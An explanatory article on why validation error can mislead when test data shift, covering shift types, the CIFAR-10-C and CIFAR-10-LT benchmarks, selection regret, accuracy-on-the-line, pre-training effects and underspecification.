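# Why validation error can mislead when trained models meet shifted test data

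## What validation error measures and how test data can shift

Validation error is the share of labelled examples held out of training that a trained model predicts wrongly. Practitioners use it to estimate how often a model will fail, to choose among candidate models and, together with the error on the training data, to work out why a model does badly. These uses assume that the held-out examples resemble the data the model will be used on later, but often they do not. An image classifier trained on clear photographs may be used in fog, and a diagnostic model may be used at a hospital where the disease is rarer than in its training data. A difference between the distributions of the held-out data and the later data is called a distribution shift, and it can make validation error misleading.

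### Training, validation and test data

Practitioners usually divide labelled data into three parts. An optimiser fits the model's parameters to the training set. Practitioners use the validation set to make the decisions the optimiser doesn't, such as the learning rate, the size of the network or when to stop training. They don't use the test set until those decisions are final. For example, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It splits the 50,000 training images 80 to 20 into training and validation sets and keeps the 10,000 test images separate.

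Two quantities are in play, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define both. Let $f$ be a model and let $\ell$ equal 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The empirical error on an evaluation set $D_e$ is the average

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and the expected error is $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over the whole distribution that supplied the examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together suffice for reading the first as an estimate of the second: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Independence and a common distribution make the estimate unbiased. The number of examples governs only its precision. For a model that errs on 5% of cases, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage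 points with 1,000 examples and about 0.2 with 10,000.

The training distribution is $P$, and the shifted test data come from a different distribution, $Q$. Validation error estimates $R_P(f)$, the expected error of model $f$ on $P$, but the model's user cares about $R_Q(f)$, and the calculation uses no data from $Q$. Collecting more validation data from $P$ makes the estimate of $R_P(f)$ more precise, but $R_P(f)$ may still differ from $R_Q(f)$. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call the guarantee narrow because it covers only new samples from exactly the training distribution.

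### Overfitting to a validation set

Validation error can mislead even when the test data hasn't shifted. Suppose a practitioner trains a hundred networks, measures each one's error on the same 1,000 images and keeps the network with the lowest error. Each measurement is an unbiased estimate of that network's error, but the lowest of the hundred tends to be too low because it was selected partly for luck on those particular images.

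Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, put a limit on the size of this effect. They consider $N$ training runs, each scored at $q$ checkpoints, and split every observed loss $L_{i,t}$ into its expected value and a chance fluctuation. If the fluctuations have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale $s$, and $\nu_\star$ is the lowest expected loss among all the checkpoints, then

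$$\nu_\star - \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i,t} L_{i,t}\Big] \le s\sqrt{2\log(Nq)}.$$

With $s$ at 0.7 points, the best of a hundred evaluations can look at most about 2.1 points too good on average, and the best of ten thousand about 3.0. So a search a hundred times as large raises the limit by less than half, while a validation set four times as large halves it. Pintelas and Livieris's inequality sets only an upper limit, so it does not prove their conclusion that a larger search inevitably makes the problem worse. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run, for example, make nearly the same mistakes, so they offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than the same number of separate models.

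Public test sets have the same problem once researchers use them to choose models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, after which new models are no longer independent of the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such reuse does not always ruin the estimate, though it can widen the error bounds considerably. The same problem arises when researchers design the rule for choosing models. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed such a rule on two image benchmarks and froze it before testing it on two others, because outcomes that had shaped the rule could not also count as evidence for it.

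Selection and shift can both make a model do worse than its validation error $\hat R_V(f)$ promised. The total gap splits into two parts:

$$R_Q(f)-\hat R_V(f)=\big[R_P(f)-\hat R_V(f)\big]+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big].$$

The first bracket comes from sampling luck and the selection that exploits it, and the second comes from the shift. A fresh sample from the training distribution is enough to estimate the first. Pintelas and Livieris call the whole gap "validation overfitting", which hides the practical difference that more validation data shrinks only the first bracket.

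### Three uses of validation error

Predicting the level of error is the most demanding use of validation error, because the rate itself has to stay the same on new data. If a classifier errs on 5% of validation images and a user plans for 5%, an error rate of 25% in service means the prediction failed, even if the model is better than its rivals.

Validation error can still identify the best model when every model does much worse on the new data, as long as their ranking stays the same. When researchers re-created the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the accuracy scores changed but the ranking of models held. *Position* (2025), a paper against scoring AI systems with tests made for humans, cites this as a reason to trust rankings over scores, but only for models trained on the same data. Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between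 accuracy on the original and shifted test data under many other shifts as well.

The remaining use of validation error is to help find out why a model performs poorly. By the conventional rule, a high training error indicates underfitting (the model has not captured even the training data), and a low training error with a high validation error indicates overfitting. *MD tree* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this rule is too coarse. Two networks had validation errors of 28.00% and 24.19%, and both had high training errors, so by the rule both were underfitting. But the first network was too small, while the second had more to gain from a change in its optimiser settings. Even with no shift in the images, validation error can rank these two networks correctly and still be of little help in fixing either.

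### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between the training distribution $p$ and the test distribution $q$.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift (covariate shift) | $q(x)\neq p(x)$ | $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ |
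| Label shift | $q(y)\neq p(y)$ | $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$ |
| Changed relation (concept shift) | $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ | nothing in particular |

Under input shift, the test data contain different inputs, or the same inputs in different proportions, but each input keeps the same label. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. A change in the relation between inputs and labels is harder to deal with. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so what a classifier learns about the word from film reviews is wrong for car reviews.

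The categories in the table overlap. By Bayes' rule, $q(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)$, so a change in class proportions also changes the probability of a label given an input. For example, an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia during an epidemic. Label shift therefore also changes the relation between inputs and labels. The change is mild because the correction factor depends only on the class, which is why reweighting by class can work. Real shifts can mix all of these categories.

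Corrupted images are the standard example of input shift, but they also fit the definition only loosely. Nakai and colleagues call their setting covariate shift only in an operational sense and do not test whether $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. Their caution seems right, because a heavily blurred photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" in the data file even though a person might well say "dog". Even the best possible classifier would make some of the extra errors on such images.

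### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are built

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the corruption benchmarks that most later work uses. They took the ImageNet validation images, which serve as test data here in spite of their name, and altered them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
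- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. The labels stay the same. Where possible, the algorithms also vary the effect from image to image, so that the fog, for example, differs in every photograph. CIFAR-10-C applies the same procedure to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which produces 750,000 corrupted images.

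Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Miller and colleagues include the extra types when they count 19 perturbations in CIFAR-10-C, so averages over "CIFAR-10-C" in two papers may not cover the same images.

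The usual summary score, mean corruption error, measures a model's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's errors over the five severities and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet. They then average these ratios over the 15 types and express the result as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has an error of 23.9% on clean ImageNet images and a mean corruption error of 76.7. This means that its errors on corrupted images are roughly three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of those images. The score is suited to comparing models, but a user who wants the level of error needs the raw error rates.

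### How CIFAR-10-LT is built

Real image datasets tend to be long-tailed, with a few classes that have many examples and many classes that have few. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 by deleting training images. Class $i$, counting from 0, keeps $n=n_i\mu^i$ of its original $n_i$ images, for some $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Cui and colleagues used imbalance ratios (the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest) of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200.

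CIFAR-10 starts with 5,000 training images per class. A ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest classes requires $\mu\approx 0.60$. Class sizes then fall from 5,000 to about 3,000, 1,800, 1,080 and so on, down to 50, which leaves about 12,400 of the original 50,000 images. At a ratio of 10, the smallest class keeps 500 images and the total is about 20,400.

Only the training data are long-tailed. Cui and colleagues left the test set unchanged, with 1,000 images in every class, and most later studies do the same. Error on this test set is therefore balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. A validation set held out from the long-tailed data has the same proportions as those data. When the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, it makes up 40% of the validation set and the smallest makes up 0.4%. Getting every image of the smallest class wrong then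 adds 0.4 percentage points to validation error and 10 points to test error.

The general relation follows from the definition of label shift. Let $\pi_{V,i}$ and $\pi_{E,i}$ be the shares of class $i$ in the validation and the test distribution, and $e_i$ the model's expected error on that class. Pintelas and Livieris write the expected test error $R_E$ in terms of the expected validation error $R_V$ as

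$$R_E(f)=R_V(f)+\sum_i(\pi_{E,i}-\pi_{V,i})\,e_i .$$

If the model is equally good on all classes, the sum is zero and changing the class proportions does no harm. The gap appears when errors are concentrated in the classes that become more common, as one expects of a model trained on long-tailed data. Pintelas and Livieris also derive an upper limit on the gap, equal to the largest possible per-class loss times $\sum_i|\pi_{E,i}-\pi_{V,i}|$. For CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 10, the limit is 59 percentage points, which is far too loose to predict the gap. The per-class errors are much more useful if the validation set has enough examples of the rare classes to estimate them.

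Cui and colleagues trained a 32-layer network with the ordinary loss and found a test error of 6.61% with balanced training data, 13.61% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 29.64% at a ratio of 100. Both the imbalance and the smaller training set contribute to this rise, since the training set at a ratio of 100 has only a quarter as many images as the balanced one. The term "validation error" can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues use it for models trained on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 10, but they scored these models on the standard balanced test set, so the figures are balanced errors. Someone who had only long-tailed data, and did not weight the classes equally, would see a different and probably lower figure.

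### Rank transfer, regret and the oracle

Validation error can be used to predict the level of test error or to rank models, and either use can fail without the other. In a small invented example, three models have validation errors of 5, 8 and 12%, and each is evaluated on two shifted test sets.

| Model | Validation error | Error on test set 1 | Error on test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 38% |
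| B | 8% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 12% | 38% | 25% |

Validation error underestimates the models' error on both test sets, by between 13 and 33 points. It still ranks the models correctly on test set 1, so someone who picks model A for its low validation error has made the best choice available. On test set 2 the ranking is wrong. Model A has an error of 38% there, 13 points higher than model C's 25%. Picking one of the three models at random would have given an error 6 points higher than model C's on average.

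Rank transfer is the rank correlation between the models' validation losses and their losses on the shifted test data. One common version, Kendall's coefficient, is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. It equals 1 on test set 1 and −1 on test set 2.

Regret measures the consequence of the choice. If $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest validation error and $f^\star$ the model in the pool with the lowest error on the shifted test data, then

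$$\text{regret}=R_Q(\hat f)-R_Q(f^\star),$$

which is 0 on test set 1 and 13 points on test set 2. A selector that always picks $f^\star$ is an oracle. It needs the test labels, so nobody can use it in earnest, and it serves only to fix the zero of the scale. Nakai and colleagues also divide regret by the distance between the best and the worst model in the pool. On test set 2 this normalised regret is 1, the worst value possible. Zero regret, for its part, does not mean a good model: on test set 1 the best choice still gets one image in four wrong.

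Rank transfer and regret can disagree in larger pools of models, though they seem to measure the same thing with three. Suppose ten models keep their order on the shifted data, except that the one with the lowest validation error drops to last place. Of the 45 pairs, 36 keep their order and 9 reverse it, so Kendall's coefficient is a fairly high 0.6, but selecting by validation error picks the worst model. If instead the best model stays best and the other nine reverse their order, the coefficient is −0.6 and the regret is zero.

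This happens with real selection methods too. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) compares six methods for choosing a vision-language model, a model that relates images to text, without using images from the task at hand. It pairs the methods and counts how often the one with the better ranking score selected the model with the higher regret. This happened in 25.7% of comparisons with one ranking score and in 43.1%, close to chance, with another. In those cases, the selected model's regret was higher by an average of 3.32 and 2.46 percentage points, respectively.

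Regret also depends on the quantity that the oracle minimises. Nakai and colleagues compute it on the gap between training accuracy and shifted test accuracy, and warn that a small gap does not necessarily mean high accuracy. A model with 85% accuracy in training and 60% on the shifted data has a gap of 25 points. On this measure, it ranks above a model with 100% and 70%, whose gap is 30 points, even though the second model makes fewer mistakes on the shifted data.

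## The view that validation error remains the best guide

Validation error can greatly underestimate a model's error on shifted data and still be the best basis for choosing a model. People who hold this view train many models, keep the one with the lowest validation error, and expect it to be the best or close to the best on the shifted data. Their evidence is mainly experimental, because classical theory gives no reason to expect models to keep the same ranking when the data shifts.

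### What the classical bound allows

Classical theory limits how far a model's accuracy can move when the distribution changes from $P$ to $Q$. In its simplest form, the limit is

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f)-\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)|\le d(P,Q),$$

where $d$ is a distance such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version for two-class problems in which the correct labels may change too. They also explain why total variation is a poor distance to use. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every event, including events that have nothing to do with a classifier's mistakes.

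Their alternative counts only the inputs on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ from a chosen class $\mathcal H$ disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_P[h\neq h']-\Pr_Q[h\neq h']\big|.$$

Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate this distance. The bound on error then becomes

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the lowest total error on $P$ and $Q$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves. The proof goes through that classifier, $h^*$. The error of $f$ on $Q$ is at most the error of $h^*$ on $Q$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $h^*$ disagree there. This rate differs from their rate of disagreement on $P$ by at most half the distance, and on $P$ they cannot disagree more often than their two errors added together. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both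 distributions, and a low error on $P$ promises little.

Estimating the distance from $m$ unlabelled inputs per distribution adds a sampling term, $4\sqrt{(2v\log 2m+\log(2/\delta))/m}$, where $v$ measures the richness of the class and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. A linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images takes 3,072 pixel values as input, so $v$ is 3,073. With 10,000 images from each distribution, the term is about 10, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

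Even a tight bound would not determine how models rank on the shifted data. Suppose the distance is 10 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy on the original data may have 80 to 100% on the shifted data, and a model with 75% may have 65 to 85%. Any two models less than 20 points apart may swap ranks. On a plot of shifted accuracy against original accuracy, the models must lie within a band around the diagonal, but they may be scattered in any way inside it.

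### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues examined where real models fall on that plot by training more than 3,000 of them, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the main experiments, they trained each model only on data from the training distribution, then measured its accuracy on held-out data from that distribution and on shifted data. The models mostly fell close to a line rather than filling a band. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for after both axes are rescaled.

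| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a re-created test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-created test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a separate benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-created test set | 219 | 0.996 |
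| Rendered household objects (pose estimation) | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Photographs from new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

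The satellite result matters most for practice because its shift came from the passage of time rather than from benchmark builders. The wildlife result is much weaker, since the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained for models trained from scratch.

A high $R^2$ also partly reflects the variety of the models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are far less accurate than modern networks, and a pool with such a wide spread can fit a line closely even if validation accuracy ranks the ten best networks in the wrong order. A conjecture by Miller and colleagues is more useful for judging the choice of a single model. It states that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained in the ordinary way on the training distribution has an accuracy on the shifted data within one percentage point of the fitted curve.

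Suppose the conjecture is right. Let $c(f)$ be the curve's prediction for model $f$, with $\hat f$ again the selected model and $f^\star$ the best one on the shifted data. Since the curve rises, $c(\hat f)\ge c(f^\star)$. The selected model falls at most one point below its prediction and the best model lies at most one point above its own, so the regret cannot exceed two points. That is small in a pool that spans 40 points, but when all the serious candidates are within a point of one another, validation error does little to distinguish them.

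Ordinary training choices did not move models off the line relating validation error to shifted error. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied the models' size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the images. In each experiment, the models moved along the line with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The same held for CINIC-10 and the satellite images. Within these limits, shifted error falls with validation error, however a practitioner lowers the latter.

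The line also gives researchers a baseline for claims about robustness. If a training method improves shifted accuracy only as much as the line predicts, it has made the model better in general but no less sensitive to the shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the image, applies this reasoning to model size. Larger models lost less accuracy. But within DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for original accuracy. The larger models did better because they were more accurate to begin with, and at equal original accuracy they did slightly worse.

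### The probit scale

The lines are straightest when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $a$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1 and 98% about 2. Accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can hold only over a limited range. The probit has no upper limit, and it spreads out the accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

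The fitted relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b.$$

If the slope $a$ is 0.7 and the offset $b$ is 0, a model with 90% accuracy has a probit of 1.282, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 81.5% on the shifted data. For a model with 95% accuracy, the probit falls from 1.645 to 1.151, and the shifted accuracy is about 87.5%. A model with 99% accuracy would have a shifted accuracy of about 94.8%.

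A validation error of 10% corresponds to an error of 18.5% on the shifted data, 5% to 12.5%, and 1% to 5.2%. As validation error falls, the gap narrows from 8.5 points to 4.2, but the ratio between the two errors grows from less than 2 to more than 5. Someone who tested one model and concluded that errors roughly double under this shift would badly underestimate a better model's error on the shifted data, even though the line ranks the two models correctly.

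### A Gaussian model that produces the line

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical setting in which the line has to appear. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, the input $x$ is drawn from a $d$-dimensional normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$.

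The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The probit of the accuracy is therefore the classifier's ratio of signal to noise, which explains why this scale suits the problem.

The shift now changes the mean to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. The vector $\Delta$ has length 1 and points in a random direction. Putting the new values into the formula gives

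$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The slope falls if the shift weakens the signal (a smaller $\alpha$) or strengthens the noise (a larger $\gamma$), and it is the same for every classifier. The second term depends on how far the classifier's weights happen to line up with $\Delta$. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is small. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

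$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. In 100 dimensions, the deviation can reach 0.136 on the probit scale, so a model with 90% accuracy before the shift may have between about 78% and 85% after it. In 100,000 dimensions, the limit is 0.004, and the shifted accuracy is within about 0.1 percentage points of 81.5%. Miller and colleagues simulated the setting in 100,000 dimensions with the same $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The linear classifiers followed the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

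The result depends on $\Delta$ being independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the weights can choose a $\Delta$ that harms some classifiers much more than others, and the linear relationship no longer holds. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the noise as well as its scale, which matters for some image corruptions. Whether these conditions hold for real photographs has to be tested. Miller and colleagues offer the theorem only as a simple case that reproduces what they saw. It has two classes and no offset, while their fitted lines have both a slope and an offset.

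### What the line leaves unknown

On the shifts where the line appears, it generally lies below the diagonal, so validation error underestimates the error on shifted data. Correcting the estimate requires the line's slope and offset, and fitting them takes labelled examples from the shifted distribution. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose instead estimating both from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data.

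Choosing a model takes less information than predicting its accuracy on shifted data. If all the candidates lie on one rising line when shifted accuracy is plotted against original accuracy, the model with the highest original accuracy also has the highest shifted accuracy, whatever the slope. But validation data cannot confirm that such a line exists, and Miller and colleagues found none for tumour images from a new hospital. They argue that a practitioner who has seen a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts, such as the next year of satellite images. This argument is of little help for an unfamiliar kind of shift.

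A position above the line is not always an advantage either. In the two-class example with a slope of 0.7, a model has 95% accuracy before the shift and 87.5% after it. If a random guess replaces its answer one time in nine, these accuracies fall to 90% and about 83.3%. The line predicts 81.5% after the shift for a model with 90% before it, so the altered model appears more robust than expected, although it is worse than the original on both test sets.

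### How pre-training moves models off the line

Many models are pre-trained on a large general dataset before they learn the task at hand. Miller and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on each task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On the wildlife photographs they followed a different line, whose position also depended on weight decay, a regularisation setting. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped the networks cope with new camera traps. That knowledge would help less with the satellite images, which were all taken from directly overhead.

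The departure was clearer for models that had no training on the task. Networks trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images directly because ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes. These networks formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. The usual loss of accuracy therefore seems to come partly from fitting the original CIFAR-10 too closely and partly from the re-created images being harder.

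CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, was slightly above the ordinary line in the same test. A little training on the task can restore a regular trend for CLIP too. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Saxena, Kim and colleagues trained many classifiers, each a new final layer on CLIP's fixed features. These classifiers followed a line on most of the shifts tested, though only weakly on the wildlife photographs.

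Selecting by validation error can mislead when the pool mixes models from two lines. Suppose ordinary models follow a line with slope 0.7 and no offset, and pre-trained models follow one with the same slope and an offset of 0.3. An ordinary model with 92% validation accuracy falls to 83.7% on the shifted data, while a pre-trained model with 88% falls only to 86.9%. Ranking by validation error is correct within each group, but across the two groups it favors the ordinary model, which does worse on the shifted data.

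Pre-training also makes it harder to tell whether test data is shifted for a given model. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites an experiment in which CLIP failed to generalise after researchers removed all non-natural images from its training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise suggests that standard tests of this ability may be too easy for large models because the pre-training data may already contain similar images. A model above the line may have seen data like the shifted test set before, in which case its position is a poor guide to how it will handle a shift that is new to it.

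### Language and vision-language models

The largest test of the trend in language models supports it within one set of training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved models and compared losses instead of accuracies. For losses $L_x$ and $L_y$ on two datasets, they found that

$$L_y\approx K(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models with the given pre-training data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. This is a rising curve, so a lower loss on one dataset goes with a lower loss on the other. Model size, context length and optimiser settings hardly moved the curve. Even the change from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different architecture, moved it only slightly. Different pre-training data moved it substantially.

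Their figures for models of about 420 million parameters show how this affects model selection. The validation loss is an average over five collections of text, and the test loss is an average over benchmark questions.

| Pre-training data | Mamba: validation | Mamba: test | Llama: validation | Llama: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
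| C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The model with the lowest validation loss in this table was trained on the Pile and has a test loss of about 4.7, while another model has a test loss of 3.88. Mayilvahanan and colleagues stress that models with the same training data are much closer together. Even so, when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama has a lower validation loss than Mamba but a higher test loss. The difference of 0.16 in test loss is about half the increase that Mamba shows when it shrinks from 421 to 368 million parameters. The curve also describes loss, not accuracy. It fits Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though Mamba never does better there than guessing.

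Saxena and colleagues found a smaller effect of pre-training data than Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. They took language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, which had different pre-training data, and trained them further on the same task. For both question answering and text classification, all the models fell on one line relating performance on the original data to performance on shifted data. They suspect that the models' pre-training data was more alike than that of vision models. The shared training on the task may also have put the models on the same line, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without such training.

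Some researchers now take the relation for granted. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as a trivial source of correlation and removes it before comparing language models' results on different shifted test sets. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that performance explains 92.4% of the variation in robustness. This is weaker support than it seems, because robustness there means giving the same answer under different configurations, which accuracy partly guarantees. A model that is right 95% of the time under each of two configurations must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions.

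A more serious objection concerns the choice of test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found the line in most of the leading benchmarks they examined. They argue that it appears because these benchmarks contain no harmful change in spurious features, which are features whose correlation with the label in the training data changes in the test data. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and under those conditions the line disappears. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that pooling dissimilar examples can produce the line. Neither objection makes the satellite result wrong, but the number of benchmarks with a line is poor evidence about kinds of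 shift that those benchmarks leave out.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) studies such a shift in current vision-language models. It asked models whether a given object was present in a photograph. Some questions were about random objects and others about objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The paper ranked 18 models by their error on the random objects and by how often they said a suggested object was present when it was absent. The rank correlation between the two was −0.15.

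Selecting from 21 models by error on 200 labelled source questions gave an average regret of 1.6 points across 32 ordinary test sets, against 4.3 for a random choice. This method did worse than a random choice on test sets where the scene suggested the wrong answer to 80% of the questions. Its average regret there was 13.6 points for images from the OpenImages collection and 12.5 for Objects365, against 11.1 and 8.7 for a random choice.

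The reversal follows from arithmetic if a misleading scene adds a fixed amount to each model's error rate. Suppose model A has an error of 5% on ordinary questions and 45% on misleading ones, while model B has 10% and 25%. Model A is better when fewer than one question in five is misleading, so it will always be chosen on validation data with few such questions, but model B is better above that threshold. The size of the loss depends on how often misleading questions cause errors. On a third collection, COCO, 80% of the questions were also misleading, but nearly every model answered them correctly, and selecting by source error lost only 2.3 points.

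## The view that validation data cannot show what a shift exposes

Two models can make equally few mistakes on validation data for different reasons. One tumour detector may rely on the shape of the cells and another on the tint of a particular hospital's stain. If shape and tint are closely correlated throughout the validation data, both detectors do well there. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them, but data from a hospital that uses a different stain will. People who hold this view accept that validation error often ranks models correctly, but object that validation data can't show when it doesn't.

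### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same expected error on the training distribution. Because the procedure distinguishes between models only by that error, arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial parameters, determine which one it returns. These models may behave very differently on shifted data, and the procedure may return a bad one even if a good one exists.

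This can happen even when the form of the model is right. A standard epidemic model has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. Infections grow at a rate of 0.15 per day when $\beta=0.35$ and $D=5$, and also when $\beta=0.2$ and $D=20$. But about 11% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, parameters that fitted the same early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The value of $D$ at which the fitting started determined the forecast.

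D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that analysts keep only one from each cluster. Using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, the researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with different variants representing the clusters. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants but varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A low correlation is partly to be expected when all the candidates are nearly equal on the validation data, but practitioners often face such a group at the end of a search.

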